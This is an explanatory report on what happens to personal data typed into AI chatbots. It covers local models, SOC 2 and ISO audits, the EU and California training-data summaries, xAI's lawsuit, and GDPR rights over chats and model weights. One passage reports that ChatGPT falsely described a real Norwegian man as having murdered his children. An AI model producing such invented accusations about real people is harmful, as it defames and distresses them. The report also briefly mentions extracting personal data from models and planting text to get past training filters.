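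Meta gains some legal protection from this too. In many lawsuits over harm from chatbots, plaintiffs argue that the company knew of a danger and failed to act. Christakis and Swire point out that a company with no readable records is harder to accuse of knowing, though plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known. They suggest that regulators, unable to examine individual cases, would have to examine how a company designs its model and safety rules. That may be a poor substitute for a bereaved family, because the chats also disappear from the user's phone by default.

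On the other side, Swire has long argued that police still have plenty of evidence despite encryption, including location records, cloud backups and details of who contacted whom. And almost all the people whose chats a vendor can read are of no interest to investigators.

Christakis thinks the right balance depends on the product. People already expect Meta not to read what they write in WhatsApp, so adding an assistant whose chats Meta can read weakens an existing promise. Vendors of standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT never made that promise, so they have a freer choice. The risk also depends on what the assistant can do. An unreadable chat that explains a hospital letter is much less worrying than an unreadable agent that can break into computer networks, and a vendor could offer the first without the second.

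Even a guarantee built into hardware lasts only as long as the company offers the product. Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages five days before it announced Incognito Chat. It said that few people used the option.

### Running a model on your own device

The worker could avoid the vendor's server by downloading an open-weight model and running it on a laptop. The hospital letter would then stay on the laptop, and no vendor could train on it, show it to a reviewer, sell it in a bankruptcy or hand it over to a court.

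A local model is also far easier to check. The worker can turn off the laptop's wi-fi, and if the model still answers, it is running locally. The app could still save the conversation and send it once the connection returns, so the most careful users keep the laptop offline or block the app's network access.

The main drawback is reduced capability, much of it due to limited memory. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers often compress weights to four bits. A model with 8 billion weights then takes about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and one with 70 billion takes 35 gigabytes, which needs an expensive laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes 500 gigabytes.

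Speed is also a limit. To produce each token with a typical small model, the computer has to read all the model's weights from memory. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can therefore produce at most about 25 tokens a second with the 4-gigabyte model and about three with the 35-gigabyte one. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, but the computer still has to store all the weights.

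In late 2026 the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, but they are generally far too large to run on a laptop. The models that fit are considerably weaker. Apple has a strong incentive to run AI on the devices it sells, but it still uses its servers for complex reasoning and for tasks that require the model to use other software.

A small local model can probably explain the terms in a hospital letter or make a reply to the manager more polite. It is more likely than a leading model to get employment law wrong or confuse two drugs, and for someone with a serious illness, a confident mistake could do more harm than a stored chat. As a compromise, the worker could have the local model remove names and dates, then ask a stronger assistant a more general question. The worker would still need to check that question for other identifying details before sending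 it.

Some risks remain on the device. A thief or a malicious program could read saved chats, and an automatic backup may copy them to a cloud service. If the model can search the web, its queries leave the laptop. On a work computer, the employer may be able to see everything. Files on a personal computer can also be obtained through legal means. The FBI found Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude by searching his home, and an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand relevant files.

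Model files in some older formats can run hidden code when a program opens them. Trail of Bits found such files in Private Processing, and Meta now loads its models in a format that contains only weights. For people downloading a model, it is safer to get a weights-only file from the developer's page.

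## What do certificates and required disclosures reveal?

Most assistants run without the hardware checks that Apple and Meta use, so anyone who wants more than the privacy policy has to rely on other documents. Accountants and certification bodies examine vendors' security, mainly for business customers. The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. These documents contain useful information about how a company works, but the office worker couldn't use them to find out whether the vendor kept the hospital letter or trained on it.

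### Who checks what

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, the procedures that protect a system and its data. For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls as of a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

Under the ISO management standards, a certification body checks that a company has a documented way to identify risks, assign responsibility, choose controls and correct failures. ISO 27001 applies to information security, ISO 27701 to personal data and ISO 42001 to AI.

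| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | ISO 27701 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Security; the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Managing information security | Managing personal data | Managing the development and use of AI |
| Who sets the criteria | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | ISO and IEC | ISO and IEC |
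| Who pays | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Period | Usually the past 3 to 12 months | Three-year certificate, with yearly checks | Same | Same |
| Who may read it | Customers and likely customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Certificate often public, audit report private | Same | Same |
| Does it test deletion? | If the vendor's controls in scope include it, on a sample | Deletion is one of 93 listed controls; the auditor may sample it | Includes rules on retention and disposal; the auditor may sample them | Not specifically |
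| Does it test exclusion from training? | Only if the vendor has made this one of its controls | No specific control | Possibly, as part of limits on how the vendor uses personal data | No; the vendor documents its data sources but may train on chats |

In a SOC 2 audit, the vendor largely decides what it promises, and the auditor checks whether it keeps those promises. A company that trains on every consumer chat can therefore get a clean report, as long as it does so securely and in line with its own commitments. In the summer of 2025, a court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. That would not have broken a policy of deleting chats within 30 days "unless the law requires otherwise", so an audit against such a policy would still have passed.

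Sampling further limits what an audit can detect. Suppose a vendor's deletion program misses 1% of chats and the auditor checks 25 of them. The chance that all 25 are gone is 0.99 to the 25th power, or about 78%, so the test will probably miss the problem, though it can catch a program that has stopped working. Auditors also start from the vendor's own description of its systems, so if an engineer copied the letter into a test database that nobody listed, they would have no particular reason to look there.

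A full SOC 2 Type II report is still worth reading because it lists the controls, the auditor's tests and any failures. A customer can learn far more from it than from a badge on a website. The accounting firm also risks its licence and reputation if it invents results.

### One vendor's trust page

OpenAI's business privacy page lists SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, but not ISO 42001. It also lists two extensions of ISO 27001 for cloud services. One, ISO 27018, limits a cloud company's use of its customers' personal data for advertising.

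OpenAI writes that its practices "align with" these standards. The certificates and the SOC 2 report define which services the auditors examined, so a careful customer would ask to see them. OpenAI does not specify on the page whether its SOC 2 report covers confidentiality and privacy, the two optional categories with criteria on disposing of data. The page is about business products and the API, so the same audits may not cover chats on a free ChatGPT account.

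OpenAI says that independent firms regularly test its infrastructure, including with simulated attacks. These tests are good for finding ways to break in, but they aren't designed to find copies of data that the company should have deleted.

### A business customer's right to audit

Under the GDPR, a contract between a controller and its processor must let the controller or an auditor it appoints carry out audits and inspections. If the worker's employer supplies the AI account, the employer can therefore ask the vendor to show that it deletes files and keeps them out of training.

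In practice, large vendors' contracts usually direct customers to the SOC 2 report. A customer that wants an inspection typically has to show why the report isn't enough, give notice, pay the costs and accept limits on what its auditor sees. Some of these conditions are reasonable, because thousands of customers share the same servers and one customer's auditor should not read another's files. Banks are in a stronger position because EU financial rules require contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A dentist's practice has the same basic GDPR audit right as any other controller, but is unlikely ever to inspect a data centre.

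Some vendors also offer customers a continuous record, such as the access logs that Anthropic provides for its most capable models. A customer can learn from such a log that a reviewer opened a conversation, but has to trust that the log is complete because Anthropic produces it.

None of this helps someone with a personal account, because they are not a data controller and have no contractual right to audit the vendor. With a work account, that right belongs to the employer, so a worker in a dispute with their employer would have to ask the employer to investigate.

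### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training (Article 53(1)(d)). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights.

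The form covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, which is material that AI models generate. Developers give the amount of each type of content in very broad bands, and the top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". A 500-token hospital letter would be less than one part in 20 billion of a dataset in that band.

A developer ticks one box on the form to indicate whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and another for interactions with its other products. It then describes those products in general terms and marks whether the data included text, images, audio or video. The form has no space for the number of conversations, the share that concerned health, or how long the developer keeps its training copies.

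OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in the EU, shows how little a required disclosure can reveal. OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model, and "Yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The answers look contradictory because people use GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT. Presumably the public had not yet used the new model, so the conversations in its training data were with older ones. A reader who saw only the "No" could wrongly conclude that the model was not trained on users' conversations.

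The "Yes" is still valuable because it confirms that OpenAI trained a named model on data from its users, whereas vendors write only "may" in their privacy policies. OpenAI ticked text, images, audio and video, so the kinds of material it could have used include a pasted letter or a photograph of one. The newest training data of any type dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release.

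In the explanation below the box, however, OpenAI again says it "may" use interactions, depending on people's settings, and links to the help page on opting out.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this timetable, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

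The prospect of fines seems to have influenced when Google and OpenAI published summaries of their training data. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Tech Policy Press reported that the few developers who had published earlier came particularly from the open-source community.

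*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, 2026) proposed a framework for judging these documents. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which scores them on transparency and usefulness, had assessed 39 summaries when enforcement began and counted 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the Commission asks for them. The doctor who signed the worker's letter therefore can't find out from a summary whether a developer collected the hospital's staff page.

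The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 training-data summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance. But an investigation may not settle whether a summary is true. The Commission will not perform "content-level audits", according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific advisers. The Commission can readily spot a box left empty, but it might not notice one ticked wrongly unless an employee or a lawsuit exposed the error.

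### California's AB 2013

California has required similar summaries since 1 January 2026 under Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). The law covers free and paid generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Developers must address twelve topics, including whether their datasets contain personal information, the datasets' sources, size and dates, any cleaning, and the use of synthetic data.

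OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI lists information from users among its sources and writes that some of its data "may include personal information". That wording doesn't show how much personal information OpenAI trained on or what kind.

The dates in OpenAI's California and EU disclosures are hard to reconcile. In California, OpenAI writes that it began collecting data around 2018. In the EU form for GPT-6 Astra, it writes that it crawled the web from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although it was founded in 2015. It may be counting older material that others had gathered, but it doesn't explain the difference in either document.

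Anthropic has also published a disclosure. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both companies describe their data broadly and leave out details of particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says other developers will probably follow their example.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that California would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

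### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a limited disclosure the next day. It argues that the law is too vague, forces the company to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He found that xAI had discussed trade secrets mostly in general and hypothetical terms. The company had not shown that its datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, 2026).

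On free speech, Judge Bernal treated the summaries as likely to be commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. He thought consumers might reasonably want to know whether a model had trained on "certain medical data", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He reasoned that a patient might use this to judge whether the model is reliable. The worker is concerned instead that the medical data might be their own, and a high-level summary is much less useful for finding that out.

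The judge also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

### What the transparency index measures

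The most systematic comparison of what AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly academic researchers has published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies scores out of 100. The researchers listed indicators, each a piece of information that a company could make public, and checked each company's documents for them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the material for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

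The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The researchers changed their criteria that year, so the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Some of the drop is real, though, because a few companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

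Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with computing power, how people use the models and the models' effects on the economy. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest for disclosure about the resources that go into a model, including data, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This may be partly because business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract.

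Companies earn points in the index for disclosing their practices, not for good behaviour. OpenAI, for instance, earned the point for explaining its data retention and deletion policy and Anthropic did not, but that doesn't mean OpenAI deletes chats sooner. Newer models have also replaced the ones scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.

### How much should outsiders see?

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Finding good data and cleaning it well is expensive, and xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. A full SOC 2 report describes how a company protects its systems, which could help attackers as well as customers. Someone who knew exactly which websites a developer uses and how it filters them could also plant text designed to get through the filters.

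By contrast, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has supported California in court. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control access to information about systems that people increasingly depend on. A legal fellow there said the companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects where it is worst.

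There are convincing arguments against publishing every detail of a system, but they are much weaker against letting an independent examiner see those details in confidence. Trail of Bits examined Meta's Private Processing this way and published 28 problems without revealing the whole system. By contrast, hardly anyone who reads a public summary can check it.

An examiner could test a vendor's promises without intruding on real people's chats. The examiner could open several hundred ordinary accounts without telling the vendor's engineers which ones, opt some out of training, and upload invented hospital letters to each. After deleting half the letters and waiting 30 days, the examiner would search the vendor's databases, backups and training sets for all of them. Deleted letters kept without a valid exception, or letters from opted-out accounts in a training set, would be clear evidence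 of a broken promise. If the search found neither, consumers would have better evidence than any SOC 2 badge gives them, although a vendor could still hide a system from the search.

None of the standards in the table requires this test. A vendor could commission it now, and it would probably cost little compared with training a model.

### Looking for the letter

Of the documents described here, the EU summary and the SOC 2 report would be the most relevant to the worker, though neither would mention the letter. The summary could confirm that the vendor trained a particular model on some users' conversations. The SOC 2 report might show that deletion worked for the chats in the auditor's sample, if the worker could get the report and it covered consumer accounts.

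Vendors hold the records that could settle what they keep and what they train on: logs of what their systems deleted, lists of backups, and indexes of the data in each training run. A court can order a vendor to produce these records in a lawsuit, and data protection authorities can also demand them. The US Federal Trade Commission has made some companies accept outside audits.

Even with those records, the letter may be hard to find. If the vendor separated the chat from the worker's account before training, a search for the worker's name or email address could miss a remaining copy. Someone would have to search for the letter's wording instead, allowing for names and dates that the vendor had removed. A worker who expects to pursue this should keep the original file and note when they uploaded it, when they deleted it and what the training setting was at the time.

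## What rights does the GDPR give over data held by AI vendors?

If the office worker lives in the EU, they can ask what happened to the hospital letter without filing a lawsuit. The GDPR lets them demand a copy of the data the vendor holds about them, object to training and have data erased, normally free of charge and within a month. It covers any vendor that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever it is based, and the UK has kept a very similar law. The main weakness is that the vendor itself searches for the data. Lawyers also disagree about whether vendors may train on health data, and about whether a trained model itself contains personal data. In October 2026 EU governments backed changes that would help vendors, but these are not yet law.

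### Who has to answer

With a personal account, the vendor is the controller, so the worker sends GDPR requests to the vendor. For users in the EU, the controller is often an Irish subsidiary, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the lead regulator for many AI companies. With a work account, the employer is usually the controller and must answer requests, and the vendor only helps. If the vendor trained on the employer's data without permission, the GDPR would treat the vendor as a controller for that use, and the worker could pursue it directly.

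If the manager pasted the hospital letter into the company's assistant, the worker can ask the employer, as controller, for a copy of the personal data in the prompt and the reply. That could help the worker in the dispute. Many people seem to use access requests in disputes with their employers. William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* counts 1,280 complaints to the DPC about access in 2025, across all sectors, and lists worsening relations between employers and employees among the causes. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* puts access requests at 42% of all complaints that year. William Fry reads the 42% as an increase on the year before, but both firms rank access as the most common subject of complaints.

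The manager and the doctor who signed the letter also have rights against the vendor, even if they have never used its chatbot. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the worker does not take on a controller's duties by mentioning these people in a private chat, but the exemption does not cover the vendor.

### Can a vendor justify training on chats?

A controller needs a legal basis for each purpose. The vendor can rely on its contract with the user to answer the worker's question, but it doesn't need to train on the letter to do that. Vendors therefore often rely on legitimate interest for training, which requires no consent, though this practice is legally disputed (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

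The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, described the test in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026. The controller must pursue a legitimate interest and need the personal data for that purpose, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the controller's. The draft is about data from websites, but the same test applies to chats.

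The vendor can usually meet the first condition. A commercial interest can count if it is lawful and the company describes it specifically. The EDPB gave developing a conversational assistant as an example in its December 2024 opinion on AI models (Opinion 28/2024).

Necessity is harder to establish, because the vendor must show that it could not do the job as well with less personal data. It could instead use invented conversations, remove names, leave out chats about health or ask for volunteers. Vendors can fairly argue that they need some real chats because invented ones are a poor substitute, but that doesn't explain why a model needs this worker's date of birth or diagnosis.

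The balancing test then depends on how sensitive the data are, what the person could reasonably expect and what safeguards the vendor offers. A clear notice and an easy opt-out strengthen the vendor's case, while survey evidence that many users don't know about training weakens it. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company could have a legitimate interest in improving its product. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. Meta had gathered the data in question from other websites and apps, whereas people who type into a chatbot at least know they are giving their words to the vendor.

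For a chat about recipes, a vendor with a prominent notice and a working opt-out would probably pass. Its case is much weaker for the hospital letter. It is weaker still for what the letter and the chat reveal about the doctor and the manager, because they never saw the notice and have no setting to change.

### The extra rule for health data

Even if the vendor passes that test, Article 9 prohibits it from using health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them, so the vendor needs both a legal basis and an exception.

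When the assistant drafts a reply to the manager, the exception for legal claims might apply, or the worker might have given explicit consent. For training, explicit consent is the most realistic exception, because the worker has not made the diagnosis public and the vendor is not providing medical care. A training switch that the vendor has already turned on does not count as explicit consent, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. If the letter were about the worker's mother, the worker could not normally consent for her.

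In the Meta ruling, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. On a strict reading, it would be unlawful to train on almost any large collection of chats without explicit consent.

Developers reply that they are not looking for health data and can't find every instance of it among billions of documents. They can point to a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice applied the ban to search engines only within the limits of what they do, which in practice means after somebody asks them to remove a link. This argument is decent for text from the public web, where the developer has no contact with the people concerned, but less convincing for chats, because the vendor could ask the user before training on an uploaded medical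 file.

The EDPB did not analyse Article 9 in Opinion 28/2024. As Article 9 is now worded, training on the letter without explicit consent looks unlawful unless the vendor first removes the health details or makes the text truly anonymous.

### Finding out what the vendor holds

The regulation gives people several rights that they can use without going to court:

| Article | What the vendor must do | Main limits |
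|---|---|---|
| 13 | Tell users, when it collects their data, why it uses them, on what legal basis, who receives them and how long it keeps them | A general privacy notice can be enough |
| 14 | Give similar information to people whose data it obtained from someone else | Does not apply if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort |
| 15 | Confirm whether it holds a person's data, supply a copy and explain how it uses them | Must respect other people's rights; can refuse clearly unfounded or excessive requests |
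| 17 | Erase data that it no longer needs or has used unlawfully, among other cases | Can keep what it needs for legal claims or for duties under EU or national law |
| 21 | Stop a use based on legitimate interest if the person objects because of their own situation | Can continue if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests |

The exception to Article 14 means the doctor may never hear from an AI developer. The EDPB accepts in its draft guidelines that a company scraping the web might not have to contact each person.

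Article 15 covers more data than an app's download button provides. An export from ChatGPT contains conversations and account details, most of which the worker can already see on screen. The vendor may also hold safety scores, reviewers' notes, a profile built from old chats and copies of chats in a training set. These are also personal data if they relate to an identifiable person.

Three rulings by the Court of Justice in 2023 strengthened this right. In a case about Austria's postal service, the court decided that people can normally learn the names of the recipients of their data, so a vendor that knows which firms received the letter can't just answer "our service providers". In a case about a Finnish bank, it decided that a customer was entitled to know when and why staff had looked up his data, though not normally which employees had. By the same reasoning, the worker could ask whether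 anyone reviewed the chat. In a dispute between a patient and a German dentist, the court decided that patients can get a first copy of their records for free without giving a reason, even if they plan to sue.

OpenAI's responses to documented requests have fallen short of this. In 2023 Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for a biography of himself and found mistakes in it. He asked OpenAI for his data, then complained to Poland's regulator that the company's answers left out how it had used his data for training. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI did not tell him which of his data it had processed for the model, where the data came from or who had received them.

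Both men were asking about text that OpenAI had gathered from elsewhere. An ordinary user's chats are much easier to find, because the vendor stores them under an account. But once the vendor has separated a training copy from that account, it can argue that it no longer knows whose copy it is. Article 11 does not require a controller to re-identify people just to answer their requests, but it lets a person supply extra details to identify themselves. The worker could send a distinctive sentence from the letter with the date of the upload, and ask the vendor to search its training sets, flagged chats and reviewers' logs for it.

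If the vendor replies that it found nothing, the worker can't check the answer, but a regulator can, by demanding records and entering premises. The worker's next step would therefore be a complaint to the authority where they live, which would usually pass a cross-border case to the lead authority, often the DPC.

### Erasing the letter and stopping its use

The delete button removes the saved chat, but a formal request under Article 17 covers every copy that relates to the worker, including those held by hosting companies and review contractors. The vendor must also tell the other recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 17 has an exception for legal claims, so a vendor facing a lawsuit can argue that it needs the chat for its defence.

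If the worker suspects that a vendor broke its promise, they may not want everything erased at once, because that would destroy their evidence. Under Article 18, a person who needs the data for a legal claim can ask the vendor to store the data and do almost nothing else with them.

An objection under Article 21 is weaker than a training switch. The worker has to explain why their situation makes the use unacceptable, though a chronic illness and a dispute with an employer should easily be reason enough. The vendor can still refuse if it has compelling reasons, except that it must always accept an objection to direct marketing. Switching training off requires no explanation and takes effect immediately, but the usual setting covers only new conversations, so the worker would still need to object to the use of older ones.

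### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If the vendor has already trained a model on the letter, the worker could have every stored copy deleted without undoing the letter's effect on the model. The right to erasure covers the model only if its weights count as personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data, because they store only statistical relationships between tokens and no information about any particular person. On this view, merely storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and people can't demand access to the weights or erasure from them. They can still use their GDPR rights over what users type in and what the system writes. The authority added that training must obey the GDPR, but that unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

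The argument about tokens is weak. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, but it still stores the document. Researchers have also extracted contact details and whole books from models. Hamburg's authority considered such attacks and thought they generally took too much effort to matter legally. This argument is stronger, but it depends on the model, and extraction can become easier.

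The DPC asked the EDPB to settle the question for the whole EU, the first time the DPC had used this procedure, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*. In Opinion 28/2024, the board rejected a general answer in favour of a test for each model. According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of ordinary queries producing such data, even by accident. The developer has to document that the model meets both conditions, or the GDPR applies to it.

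The board did not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. By that standard, a large model trained on the open web would be unlikely to qualify as anonymous, since extraction has worked on several such models. A small model trained with strong differential privacy would be much more likely to qualify.

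Even then, the worker's position would be uncertain. A model can fail the test because it reproduces a doctor's phone number that appeared on hundreds of web pages, even if nobody could recover anything from a letter uploaded once. The GDPR would then apply to the model, but the vendor could argue that it contains no data about the worker to erase.

Two court rulings from 2025 are relevant to the dispute but don't resolve it. In September, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about an EU banking authority that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one company and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people. The same might be true of weights, because a vendor that still has the training data can identify far more than a stranger who downloads the model. In November, a Munich court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI found that the company's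 models contained song lyrics, since simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce them. The case was about copyright rather than personal data, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights hold only fragments.

### False statements about real people

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb has used this requirement to challenge vendors over what their models write. In the case of the wrong date of birth, noyb reports that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. OpenAI could block answers about the man only by blocking all information about him.

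A second, more serious complaint, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped giving that answer after OpenAI let it search the web, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

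On Hamburg's view, noyb's complaints should concern only the system's answers, and a reliable filter would be enough. If the weights are personal data, a filter only hides the data, and the vendor would still have to correct or erase it. That duty would be hard to apply in Holmen's case, because the model probably invented the murders from general patterns, and the weights may have held no record of them for OpenAI to correct.

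Someone in the worker's position can realistically ask the vendor to delete the letter from its storage and training sets, leave it out of the next model, and block it if the current model ever reproduces it. Removing the letter's influence from the current model would require costly retraining, but Article 17 has no general exception for expensive erasures. The EDPB wrote in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. Regulators would probably issue such an order in response to a pattern of violations rather than one letter.

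### Duties that apply before anyone complains

Users must make a request to exercise their rights, but vendors also have duties that apply from the start. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, so a product's initial settings should use only the data needed for each purpose. A chatbot can answer questions without training on them, so a training setting that is on by default is hard to defend. The vendor could reply that training is a separate purpose that does require the chats, in which case the question is again whether training passes the legitimate-interest test.

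A controller must write a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The GDPR specifically requires one for using health data on a large scale. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting. These assessments would contain the reasoning outsiders most want to see, such as why the vendor thinks it needs real medical chats, but the vendor does not have to publish them.

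Regulators influence some products before launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which technology companies discuss planned AI products with the commission's supervisors, and reports that these discussions increased significantly between 2021 and 2025. They can fix a bad default before it affects millions of people. But they are largely private, so users can't tell which protections the regulator asked for or which the company declined to add.

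An Irish subsidiary needs a legal mechanism to send the hospital letter to servers in the United States. Companies can join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in 2023, or sign standard contract clauses. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. China has no such approval, so a company that sends data there has to show that the data will have equivalent protection. The largest fine in the DPC's 2025 figures, €530 million, was for TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China, according to William Fry. None of these mechanisms protects the letter from foreign court orders. The US order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats initially covered European users too.

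Articles 42 and 43 provide for GDPR certification, in which an accredited body checks particular uses of data against criteria that regulators have approved. Certification is voluntary and lasts up to three years, and the company remains responsible for obeying the law. Regulators have not approved SOC 2 or the ISO certificates on vendors' trust pages as GDPR certifications. A GDPR certificate for "training on consumer chats" would be more informative than any of these, because the certifier would have to examine that activity.

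### The plan to write AI training into the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c would have recognised legitimate interest as a basis for developing and running AI systems. The industry group EAIF (2026) supported it, noting that the ordinary balancing test would still apply, with extra safeguards and a right to object that companies could not override. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the article. If lawmakers kept it, they wanted greater transparency and a clear right to object, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

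The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected the article at first. Their draft of 15 April explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*, report that a draft of 21 May brought the idea back in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding as an article is.

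In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) argued that a recital "does not give businesses the certainty they need" and that countries might interpret it differently. By then Ireland had taken over the Council presidency and was circulating a draft that restored a full article, now numbered 88bis. Member states agreed a position that included the article on 21 October.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
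|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, but disputed | Expressly recognised | Expressly recognised |
| Balancing test | Required | Required | Required |
| Right to object to AI training | The person gives reasons; the company can sometimes refuse | Unconditional | The same as today |
| Health data in training sets | Needs one of the ten exceptions | New exception | Narrower new exception |

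Cornelißen explains that under the Council's exception, a training set may contain health data only incidentally and as a residue. A company may not collect such data deliberately and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Barczentewicz (2026) writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the May draft's exception expressly excluded data collected through prompts. If the final law does the same, the exception will help developers who scrape the web but will not allow a vendor to train on a diagnosis that a user typed into a chat.

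The most forceful criticism comes from noyb's *AI* (2026), in which the organisation's founder, Max Schrems, calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". Noyb argues that AI companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights, including for decades-old chats and posts and for people who were never customers. It also points out that the safeguards in Article 88bis add nothing because they refer to duties that companies already have.

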